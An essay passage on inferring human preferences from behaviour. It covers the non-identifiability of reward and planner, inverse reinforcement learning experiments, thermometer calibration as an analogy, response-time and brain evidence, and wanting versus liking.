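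In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) present a program that infers preferences, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting together. Its input is the path a figure takes through a small grid of streets with two donut stores, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. One figure, Alice, heads for the café by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in. The researchers call her naive because she didn't foresee that she would give in. Another, Beth, takes a longer route to the café to avoid the donuts, and they call her sophisticated because she foresees her own weakness.

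In the most informative test, the figure went to a donut store twice and took the longer route to the café once. A program that didn't account for temptation would infer a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a 59% probability that the figure preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people who saw the same walks also judged that it did.

The agreement is modest evidence, because the human figure had a margin of error of seven percentage points and the true share could be below half. An experiment with 120 people provides better support. They rated possible explanations of Alice's and Beth's walks and gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. But they had already seen walks that suggested a preference for the café.

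Both experiments measure the program against human judgment because the researchers had no other standard. They name finding another as a priority for later work. If the intended decomposition is the one that matches considered human judgment, this is a reasonable test of whether a program finds it, though it can't show that the human judges are right.

The program also had substantial assumptions built in before it received any data on how people walked. It allowed an agent to discount hyperbolically or not at all, and a discounting agent to be either naive or sophisticated. It treated utility before discounting as what the agent prefers. It also assumed that an agent is never less likely to choose an action with higher expected utility. Its formula makes each action's probability proportional to e^(αEU), where EU is the action's expected utility and α runs from 0, for random choice, up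 toward perfect maximization. If α could be negative, reversing the signs of α and every utility would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Ruling out negative values of α excludes this sign-flipped decomposition before any data arrive.

False beliefs add another unknown. When Beth takes the long way to the café, she may be avoiding donuts, or she may be heading for the noodle shop without knowing it is closed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that behavior only partly identifies what an agent believes about the world. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that Evans and colleagues didn't formally work out which preferences their method can identify.

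A person's error can even help an observer infer her preferences, if he understands the error. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two prizes lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever prize she prefers, so her behavior doesn't reveal her preference. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the prize she likes better. The observer learns more from the overoptimistic person, but only if he knows about her bias.

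### Learning the planner from data

Psychologists haven't discovered every bias, so a list of named ones will always be incomplete. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a program could learn the planner itself. Their example is a student who allows a month for a paper that she expects to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. She may have wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. We can tell which is more likely because we know people, but a program that assumes people make only random errors can't.

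They accepted that learning the planner from nothing is impossible and tried adding a little information in two ways. Both assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. In the first, the program is also given the person's rewards (what she wants) in some of the tasks, works out her planner from those, and uses it to infer her rewards in the rest. In the second, the program isn't given any of her rewards. It starts with a planner that imitates a rational agent, then adjusts both planner and rewards to fit her behavior.

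The experiment used twelve kinds of simulated people, including rational, shortsighted, overconfident and hyperbolic ones, each with and without random errors. They moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried positive or negative rewards. The program saw 8,000 examples of behavior, and in the first method 7,000 of them came with the true rewards. The researchers then calculated what share of the maximum possible reward someone would collect by planning perfectly for the rewards the program had inferred. They also tested how well the program predicted behavior after the walls had moved.

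| Method | Share of possible reward, average over all twelve kinds | Correct predictions of a rational agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Start from a rational planner, then adjust planner and rewards together | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Assume random errors only | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Adjust planner and rewards in turn, with no rational start | −3.9% | 63.0% |
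| Adjust planner and rewards together, with no rational start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last two rows matter most. Without the rational start, the program recovered essentially nothing of what the simulated people wanted, yet it predicted their behavior at least as well as the other versions did. The 2.6% figure is the same for all twelve kinds of agent, which is odd and may be a quirk of that version. But the version that adjusted planner and rewards in turn failed in the same way, so the conclusion does not depend on that figure. Theorem 1 implies that a program can predict behavior well and still be completely wrong about values, as happened in this experiment.

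The first four rows are more encouraging. With only a rough assumption that agents are nearly rational, the program recovered 86% of the reward, even when the agents had biases that nobody had described to it. Shah and colleagues were cautious about this success. Their neural network only approximates planning, and the approximation reduced how much of the reward it recovered. When the agent was rational, an exact model of a rational agent recovered 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. But the exact model recovered only 8.7% when the agent was rational except for random errors.

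The researchers also had an advantage that nobody has with real people, because they had chosen the true rewards themselves and so knew them. To use the first method on the coffee drinker, someone has to tell the program what she wants in a few matters before it can work out the rest. The program then has examples of how her planner acts on known wants, which the neighbor at his window lacked. Learning her planner from these examples is ordinary induction, but the method doesn't supply the first few wants.

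They may be easy to supply. Nobody doubts that she wants to keep her hand off a hot stove. If she reliably avoids it, and plans in the same way about everything, she can't be someone who always does the opposite of what she wants. But Shah and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that people have the same biases across many tasks. The drinker may act sensibly around stoves and still thwart herself when she chooses coffee. If so, her behavior near stoves is no evidence of whether she acts for or against her wants in the café.

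The assumed planner will never be exactly right either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a complete account of how preferences lead to behavior would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. They therefore ask how much errors in the planner matter. Researchers can manage a small error if it causes only a small error in the inferred reward, but the problem may be insurmountable in practice if a small error can cause a large one. They derive exact conditions under which the standard models still give correct inferences when the agent departs from them.

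In experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate describe, assuming the wrong planner could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the assumed planner improved. Errors from scientific instruments usually shrink in the same way as the instruments improve, so this result gives the induction view some support. But the researchers could see the errors shrink only because they already knew the true reward, which counts against that view.

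### How physicists learned to trust thermometers

*Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes a similar problem that physicists once faced in measuring temperature. To make a thermometer, one can mark where the mercury stands in freezing water and in boiling water, then divide the distance into 100 equal parts. This assumes that mercury expands evenly as it warms. Checking that assumption requires knowing the temperatures in between, which requires a thermometer that already works.

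Alcohol and mercury thermometers made in the same way disagree between the fixed points, so deciding which to trust was a practical problem. A reading depends on both the temperature and how the liquid responds to it, just as behavior depends on both a reward function and a planner. Anyone could therefore defend the alcohol thermometer by claiming that mercury expands unevenly.

In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc tried to settle the matter by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50, and mercury thermometers came closest to that reading. But this calculation assumes that warming water by a degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature, which nobody could check without a reliable thermometer.

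In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that assumed much less. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures, because those made from different kinds of glass gave different readings in the same bath. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when he filled them to different densities. So Regnault could reject mercury for precise work at high temperatures without knowing the true temperature of anything.

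His test still assumed what Chang calls the principle of single value, which is that a bath has only one temperature at a time, so if two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong. The test also couldn't prove that air thermometers were right, since instruments can agree because they share an error. More support came later, when William Thomson defined temperature through the theory of heat instead of through any particular substance, and experiments showed that air thermometers needed only small corrections to match his definition.

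We can apply Regnault's test to ways of finding out what people want. Suppose an experimenter has the coffee drinker look at the last digits of some number, then asks what she would pay for a box of chocolates. She offers $20 after high digits and $12 after low ones. If he has her choose between the chocolates and various sums of cash, she switches to the cash at $15 whatever the digits. Asking for a price is then like using a mercury thermometer, whose readings vary with the type of glass. The experimenter can distrust the prices she states without knowing what the chocolates are worth to her.

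This is a real gain, because it finds an error by comparing choices with one another, without anyone having to name the bias in advance. But the experimenter has to assume that the chocolates have the same value to her whatever digits she has just seen. Theorem 1 doesn't require this, since she may simply like to pay according to the digits. Hardly anyone would believe that she does, or that a bath has a different temperature for each kind of glass.

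It is less clear that coffee has a single value to her. Suppose every method the experimenter tries in the morning indicates that she wants coffee, and every method he tries in the evening indicates that she wants to give it up. The methods within each set agree with one another, so both sets pass Regnault's test. If she has one lasting attitude to coffee, at least one set is wrong and the test doesn't show which, but if she wants different things at different hours, neither is wrong.

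Agreement among methods also can't establish whether she wants an outcome or wants to avoid it. If several methods, each with its own planner, all yield the same reward function R, reversing every planner makes them all yield −R, so the reversed methods agree exactly as well as the originals.

Agreement among thermometers doesn't show which end of the scale is hot. Anders Celsius's original scale gave boiling water 0 degrees and freezing water 100, which caused no confusion because anyone could tell hot water from cold by touch. Physicists could also connect temperature to other phenomena, such as melting wax and the pressure of steam. Choices, however varied, connect only with other choices, so an observer needs another kind of evidence to tell the direction of a person's values.

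### Which assumptions data can test

Some of the assumptions in these studies are ordinary scientific auxiliaries, like the assumed number of planets in the calculation of Uranus's orbit. One example is whether the coffee drinker discounts exponentially or hyperbolically. If we assume that she tends to choose what she prefers, the two hypotheses predict different numbers of cups, so we can test them by offering her a headache-free blend. How random her choices are, and whether she plans in the same way at home and in the café, are similar questions. The tests may be harder than in astronomy, because people change while an experimenter watches them and nobody can rerun a life in different surroundings, but this is a difference of degree.

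More choice data cannot test two other assumptions. One is that her planner selects actions to satisfy her wants, not to frustrate them. The other is that certain features of the planner, such as her impatience, are errors. Changing either assumption can change what a helper should do for her without changing the probability of any choice. For example, an account that reverses both her wants and the planner's aim predicts the same choices as the original, so no choice in any setting could count against the reversed account and not the original. Both assumptions resemble Reichenbach's decision to set universal forces to zero, which no measurement can test.

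An assumption isn't doubtful just because it is untestable in this way. No pattern of choices can prove that people generally seek what they want, but nobody seriously believes that they generally avoid it. Shah and colleagues' program needed little more than a rough version of this assumption to go from recovering almost none of the reward to recovering most of it. Where everyone would make the same assumption, inferring values may in practice be no harder than many problems in science.

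The assumption about errors is harder to justify, because people disagree about it in exactly the cases where a helper needs it. With enough blends of coffee, an experimenter could measure to three decimal places how much the drinker discounts tomorrow's headache. Her doctor may call this discounting shortsighted, and she may reply that she would rather enjoy today, even if both accept all the measurements.

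## Whether words, brain data and response times can settle it

The coffee drinker's choices don't determine whether her planner aims at what she wants or away from it, or which features of the planner are errors. But people also talk about their choices and hesitate over some of them, and scientists can examine their brains. This evidence might favor the intended decomposition even though choices don't.

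### What people say about their own mistakes

In the 2019 discussion of Kokotajlo's comparison with physics, one participant argued that Armstrong and Mindermann had proved the wrong theorem. Their theorem concerns which decompositions fit what a person does, but people also say things like "if I were more rational, I would be exercising instead of watching television." Someone who says this is describing the decomposition itself, by classing the television as a mistake and the exercise as what they want. If the participant was right, such remarks give people who study values an advantage over physicists, who have no comparable statements about how nature divides into laws and initial conditions.

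The participant accepted that the theorem might still apply to a mind picked at random from all possible minds. But with an alien from our own universe, we could use what we know about how it probably evolved and anything it told us about its values.

Armstrong replied that a statement is another action, and that we need some way of knowing whether the speaker is telling the truth. The complete policy already includes everything the coffee drinker would ever say. Suppose she tells a friend that she wants to give up coffee. On the fully rational decomposition, she gets a point for saying so at that moment. On the indifferent one, the sentence is part of her routine. On the sign-flipped one, she longs for coffee and acts against that desire in what she says, just as she does in the evening. All three decompositions give the sentence a probability of 1.

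Her words become evidence once we assume something about how often people speak truly about their wants. Suppose that she wants either to give up coffee or to keep drinking it, that she tells her friend one or the other, and that people in her position speak truly with probability τ. If she says she wants to give it up, the likelihood ratio in favor of her wanting to is

τ / (1 − τ).

If τ is 0.9, the ratio is 9, and Ben, who started at odds of 1 to 9, moves to even odds. If τ is 0.5, he learns nothing. If τ is 0.1, the same sentence lowers his odds to 1 to 81. Asking her again may not help, because someone who misreports her wants today will probably misreport them tomorrow.

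Ben can check whether she tells the truth about other subjects. If she says she has an umbrella in her bag, he can look. If she is right about 99 out of 100 such things, ordinary induction gives him some reason to believe her about coffee too. That reason is weaker than it looks, because vanity and politeness give people reasons to misreport what they want, and those reasons don't apply to umbrellas.

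Survey researchers deal with this problem all the time. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) offers a method that uses response times to measure bias in survey answers, so that researchers can adjust for it. Armstrong has suggested that neuroscience could show whether people are sincere when they call it a bias to pay more after seeing high digits, though he admitted that he might have been "a bit glib" about what neuroscience can do at present.

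Sincere people can also be wrong about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people are partly blind to their own biases, and give this as one reason not to rely solely on a person's own account of her rationality. For example, the coffee drinker's doctor may have convinced her that her morning cup is a lapse. If she says it is, her statement is good evidence of what she believes she wants, but weaker evidence of what she actually wants.

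### How long a choice takes

People take longer to choose between things that are close in value. Psychologists have found the same pattern in tasks with a correct answer, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger, and in matters of taste, such as picking a favorite color. The pattern is odd to an economist, because people spend the most time on the choices that matter least to them. The usual explanation is that the brain takes longer to tell two similar values apart.

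In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) use this pattern to solve a problem with inconsistent choices. Let v be how much more the coffee drinker favors coffee than tea when she chooses between them. She takes coffee when v is positive and tea when it is negative. Since v varies from day to day, the researchers treat its average as her preference.

A woman who chooses coffee over tea on 60 of 100 mornings may still prefer tea on average. Let v be how much more she values coffee than tea on a given morning, and suppose it is 1 on the 60 coffee mornings and −3 on the 40 tea mornings. The average of v is then (60 − 120)/100 = −0.6, in favor of tea. Economists usually exclude such cases by assuming that v varies symmetrically around its average, but choices alone can't test that assumption.

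Response times can, provided that she chooses faster when v is further from zero. Let p be the share of mornings on which she takes coffee, and let F(t) be the share of her choices of a given drink that she makes within t seconds. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that she likes coffee at least as much as tea if, for every t,

F_tea(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × F_coffee(t).

For any time limit we set, she must have made at least as many coffee choices as tea choices within it. The invented figures below show one case that meets this condition and one that doesn't.

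| Time limit | Coffee choices within the limit | Tea choices, if she is slow to pick tea | Tea choices, if she is quick to pick tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 seconds | 30 | 15 | 35 |
| 4 seconds | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| None | 60 | 40 | 40 |

If she is slow to pick tea, coffee is ahead at every limit, so she prefers coffee. If she is quick to pick tea, tea is ahead at one and two seconds, so the condition fails. We then can't tell which she prefers, because a few strong urges for tea might outweigh many weak ones for coffee.

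The condition works because every time limit corresponds to some size of v. If she chooses coffee within two seconds, v is above some number c, and if she chooses tea within two seconds, v is below −c. The condition therefore means that v is above c at least as often as it is below −c, for every c. The average of v is

∫ [P(v > c) − P(v < −c)] dc, taken over all c from 0 upward,

and it can't be negative if the expression in brackets never is. Nobody has to know how v is distributed or exactly how fast she chooses at each value of v.

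If v does vary symmetrically, response times can also show how she ranks two drinks that nobody has ever offered her together. Suppose she picks coffee over water on 90 mornings out of 100, and tea over water on 80 out of another 100. Her fiftieth-fastest coffee choice took 1.2 seconds, and her fiftieth-fastest tea choice took 2 seconds. Because v is above its average on half of all mornings, the fiftieth-fastest choice shows how quickly she chooses when v is average. She is faster with coffee, so coffee beats water by more than tea does, and she should prefer coffee to tea.

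In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested this on two existing datasets in which people chose repeatedly between gambles. The method correctly predicted 76% and 72% of the choices not used to infer the preferences. Standard methods, which assume particular formulas for utility and errors, correctly predicted at most 60% and 59%. An earlier test with snacks gave 81%. When the researchers added a stronger assumption about errors to predict exact choice frequencies, the method lost its advantage.

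The researchers have made a clear gain by replacing an assumption about hidden errors with one about speed, for which psychologists have a great deal of evidence. But the percentages measure success in predicting choices, and an account with the signs reversed would predict the same choices. Suppose the coffee drinker's planner picks whatever she likes less, so she takes coffee when v is negative, and she still chooses faster when v is further from zero. Every number in the table stays the same, but the method now implies that she prefers tea.

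The method also treats any quick choice as a sign of strong preference. If she reaches for her morning coffee in half a second out of habit, the method will imply that she likes coffee very much, though her doctor would call the same quick choice a lapse.

Theorem 1 also covers response times. If we divided the morning into tenths of a second and counted waiting as an action, the complete policy would include every hesitation.

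### Two programs for one poker hand

Brain data are different, because two people could behave identically in every situation while different things happen in their heads. Armstrong and Mindermann explore this with a game of Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. Alice holds two kings. The shared cards are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven, which gives her three kings and two tens. Her opponent, Bob, can beat this only if he holds the other two tens. That is one of 990 pairs he could have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold and concede the hand, but she calls, which makes them compare cards.

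She may want the money and expect to win. Or she may want Bob, expect to lose, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Now suppose that Alice is a computer program and that we can read it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two versions:

1. Estimate the chance of winning from the cards. Call if it is more than one half, and otherwise fold.
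2. Estimate the chance of winning from Bob's behavior. Call if it is less than one half, and otherwise fold.

Both programs call in this hand. The first seems to be aimed at money and the second at Bob, so the code appears to reveal a difference in goals that can't be seen in the call.

The two programs would behave differently in other poker hands. If Bob looked nervous, for instance, the second would fold. Armstrong accepts this in an online post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*. With a human Alice, we could watch how she responds when Bob flirts, or what she does if she sees his cards. But he argues that we would interpret her behavior using assumptions about how people show love and greed. There could also be an Alice who wants Bob but acts in every situation exactly like someone who wants money. She would not be human as we understand humans, but no behavior could reveal what she wants,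 so we would have to examine her internal workings.

Looking inside the program helps only if its variables mean what their names suggest, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out. The second program calculates a number from Bob's behavior, and the number is low when he seems confident. The programmer named it "chance of winning". But suppose Alice thinks Bob is a bluffer who acts confident when his cards are bad. Then we could rename the number "chance that Bob has the better hand" without changing the rest of the code. On that reading, she calls because Bob probably has the worse hand, and she wants the money after all.

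In another post, *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, Armstrong suggests what might settle the bluffing problem. Suppose Bob plays confidently and then turns out to have strong cards. If Alice's program then lowers the number it gives to confident play, the number behaves like her chance of winning, and if the program raises it, the number behaves like Bob's. It would also help if the program used Alice's own cards in the calculation, since a number that rises as her cards improve is probably about her prospects and not Bob's.

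This test assumes that the program learns sensibly from experience. Armstrong's second example removes that assumption. In the word game Codenames, Bob gives Alice a one-word clue and she has to guess which card he means. The remaining cards are "Dolphin", "New York", "Comet" and "Lice", and his clue is "Aquatic". Alice's program has a map of how closely Bob associates words. The map puts "New York" closest to "Aquatic", perhaps because the city is on the coast, so she picks it and loses. The map also becomes less accurate with every round.

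Alice may be trying to win with a terrible idea of how Bob thinks, or she may be losing on purpose. If her map of what Bob means stood alone, we might do better to relabel it as a map of what he does not mean. But if it belongs to a larger part of the program that becomes active whenever Alice sees Bob or thinks about him, and that part works well in other respects, Armstrong thinks we could say that she is trying to understand Bob and failing. We could then identify a mistake from the program around it, which we could not do from any list of her guesses. We would still have to judge how much of the surrounding program must work properly before we call the rest a mistake.

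### Dictionaries for the inside of a network

Brains and artificial neural networks have no variable names. To describe what a network is computing, an investigator needs a dictionary that translates its internal states into terms such as "belief" or "chance of winning". The description then depends on both the network and the dictionary, much as a policy depends on both a reward function and a planner.

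Armstrong illustrates the difficulty by drawing an agent as a set of boxes. Observations feed into a box for beliefs and a box for preferences, and both feed into a box that selects actions. If someone erases the labels, we can swap "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing any arrows. We can also shrink both boxes to bare wires and count everything else as action selection. This gives us the indifferent decomposition again, and it is simpler than the sensible labeling because we don't have to specify where one box ends and the next begins.

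A staircase lamp shows both what inspection can achieve and where it fails. The lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up. A controller could work this out in two ways:

- It checks whether at least one switch is up and whether both are, and lights the lamp if the first is true and the second false.
- It checks whether only the left switch is up and whether only the right one is, and lights the lamp if either is true.

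The lamp behaves the same way in both cases. Suppose we open a controller and find that it stores two numbers, which take these values:

| Switches up | First number | Second number | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Off |
| Left only | 1 | 0 | On |
| Right only | 1 | 0 | On |
| Both | 1 | 1 | Off |

The stored numbers are the same for "left only" and "right only", so whatever dictionary we used, we couldn't work out from them whether only the left switch is up. This lets us rule out the second method, which we could never have done by watching the lamp.

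Suppose another controller has a different internal state for each of the four settings. One dictionary can translate these states into "at least one" and "both", and another can translate them into "only the left" and "only the right", so both methods fit. In general, if every input leaves a network in a different state and we can use any dictionary, then any method that gives the right answers will fit what we observe inside. We can build the dictionary by listing, for each state, the values that the method would have at that point.

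A stronger test is to change the internal states and check whether the output changes as the method predicts. This excludes many descriptions, but a dictionary with few enough constraints can often pass it too. If the network has enough states, the dictionary can match each combination of values in the method with a state that produces the required output.

This closely resembles Theorem 1, whose proof uses a planner that produces the policy by itself and ignores the reward function. An unrestricted dictionary similarly performs the computation that the description attributes to the network. The remedy is also similar, since we have to limit what the dictionary may do. We might allow only simple translations, such as weighted sums of the network's activity, or fix the dictionary on one set of inputs and test it on others. These rules are reasonable, but a network could store something in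 a form too complex for a simple dictionary to translate, and we would then miss it.

Armstrong proposes further restrictions for people: preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, sudden changes in preference should accompany personal crises, and red faces and shouting should indicate anger. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, a machine could work out the rest of our understanding of one another from a few such rules. In the pessimistic scenario, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even many examples wouldn't separate them. He thinks it is worth investigating which scenario we are in.

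One of his readers gave a reason for optimism. Hockey teams switch ends after the first period. If we describe what a team is trying to do separately from how it plays, we have to change only which net the team is shooting at. Otherwise we would have to describe everybody's movements again. An observer with no human instincts would therefore have a good reason to think in terms of preferences. This is a strong argument for separating goals from skill, but it doesn't tell us whether the teams want to score or concede, because someone who believed that both teams want to concede and always thwart themselves would also have only one thing to change.

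Another reader asked whether a brain has to contain preferences at all. Preferences might be something that observers calculate from many parts of the brain, as economists calculate national income from millions of sales, though no single shop contains it. Economists can still get the figure wrong, but they first had to agree on what to include.

### Wanting and liking

Armstrong proposes looking in the brain for what he calls proto-preferences. When people imagine situations, they label some of the outcomes as better or worse, and a proto-preference is one of these mental models together with its label. He thinks the proposal avoids the theorem because two people with the same policy could have different labels in their heads. He adds that treating the combined labels as the person's actual preferences still requires a normative assumption.

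A critic of *Figuring out what Alice wants* doubted that anyone could tell a person's own labels from those of the people she imagines. When the coffee drinker imagines how her doctor sees her habit, her mental model of the doctor has its own labels. Investigators would also have to decide whether reflexes express values. Armstrong thought that they don't, but that people's attitudes toward their reflexes do. The critic predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to read such labels within ten years, but was still more optimistic about this approach to learning values than about any other.

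Even a perfect brain scanner might not show whether a person's brain rates something as good or bad. If it found that the coffee drinker's brain gives evening coffee a score of −1, we wouldn't know whether that was a bad rating, since lower scores might be better. To interpret the score, we have to connect it with something we already know to be good or bad, and pleasure is an obvious candidate.

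The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have studied pleasure in rats separately from the pursuit of it. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain, stop seeking food and will starve with food in front of them. But if an experimenter puts sugar water in their mouths, they still lick their lips normally. Extra dopamine can make rats work harder for sugar without showing more signs of enjoying it. Berridge calls the drive to get something "wanting" and the pleasure of having it "liking".

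This kind of evidence can help with the sign-flipped account. Ben believes that the coffee drinker loves coffee and thwarts herself every evening. If he means that she would enjoy an evening cup, he is making a claim about her pleasure, and her reactions to the taste can count for or against it. He could save his account by insisting that gaping is a sign of delight, but he would then have to say the same about babies and about his own face when he bites into something bitter, which he knows is unpleasant.

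However, separating wanting from liking also complicates the question. The coffee drinker now has a drive to drink her morning cup, a degree of pleasure in drinking it, and a resolution to give it up. Even if scientists can one day measure all three precisely, a friend who wants to help her will still have to decide which to act on.

### Calibrating on easy cases

Suppose we record everything about a person, including her choices, words, hesitations and the activity of every cell in her brain. We can then redefine a planner as a rule that turns a reward function into a complete record of this kind. The proof of Theorem 1 still works, because for any reward function, some planner produces her record. We can therefore escape the theorem with new kinds of evidence only if we also assume a link between that evidence and what she wants.

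The same is true of any instrument, including a thermometer. Scientists deal with this by first testing an instrument on cases where they know the answer in some other way, then using it where they don't.

Most of the linking assumptions in this research can pass that sort of test. Experimenters know which of two numbers is larger, so they can check that people answer faster when the difference is greater. Ben can look in the coffee drinker's bag for the umbrella. A programmer can watch how Alice's program revises its estimate after Bob shows his cards. In each case we extend a rule from known cases to unknown ones, and later evidence could show that we were wrong. For these assumptions, the critics who see only the old problem of induction are right. Evidence about what goes on inside the coffee drinker can change the relative probability of different accounts of her drives, pleasures and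 beliefs.

The same procedure runs into trouble with mistakes. To calibrate a detector of mistakes, we need some mistakes that nobody disputes. If she puts salt in her coffee instead of sugar, everyone, including her, will agree that it was a mistake. But drinking her morning cup is not obviously the same kind of case. If a detector calibrated on salt and sugar classed it as a mistake, the friends who think she is right to enjoy it could object that giving in to a pleasure is nothing like picking up the wrong jar. To add cases of giving in to pleasure to the calibration, we would first have to decide which of them were mistakes, and her friends disagree about that.

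An experiment could show how serious this trouble is. Researchers could recruit several hundred people who sometimes say they want to break a habit, such as drinking coffee or looking at their phones in bed. They would begin with wants and slips that nobody disputes, such as a thirsty person's wish for water or a wrong button press in a game with a cash prize. One team would build a detector of lapses from what the participants say, another from their response times, a third from their facial reactions and a fourth from their brain activity. The researchers would then apply each detector, unchanged, to the disputed habit. Other teams would repeat the work with different undisputed slips.

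If the detectors agreed about who was lapsing, regardless of which slips the teams started from, that would be good evidence that lapses are a single kind of thing that science can find. The undisputed wants would also fix the direction, which agreement among methods can't do by itself. If the detectors disagreed, or if their results changed with the choice of slips, more measurement would probably not help, because the teams would be measuring different things under the same name.

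Even if all four detectors classed a participant as lapsing every morning, she might answer that she has thought it over and is happy with her coffee. The researchers would then have to decide whether her account or the detectors' classification was correct.
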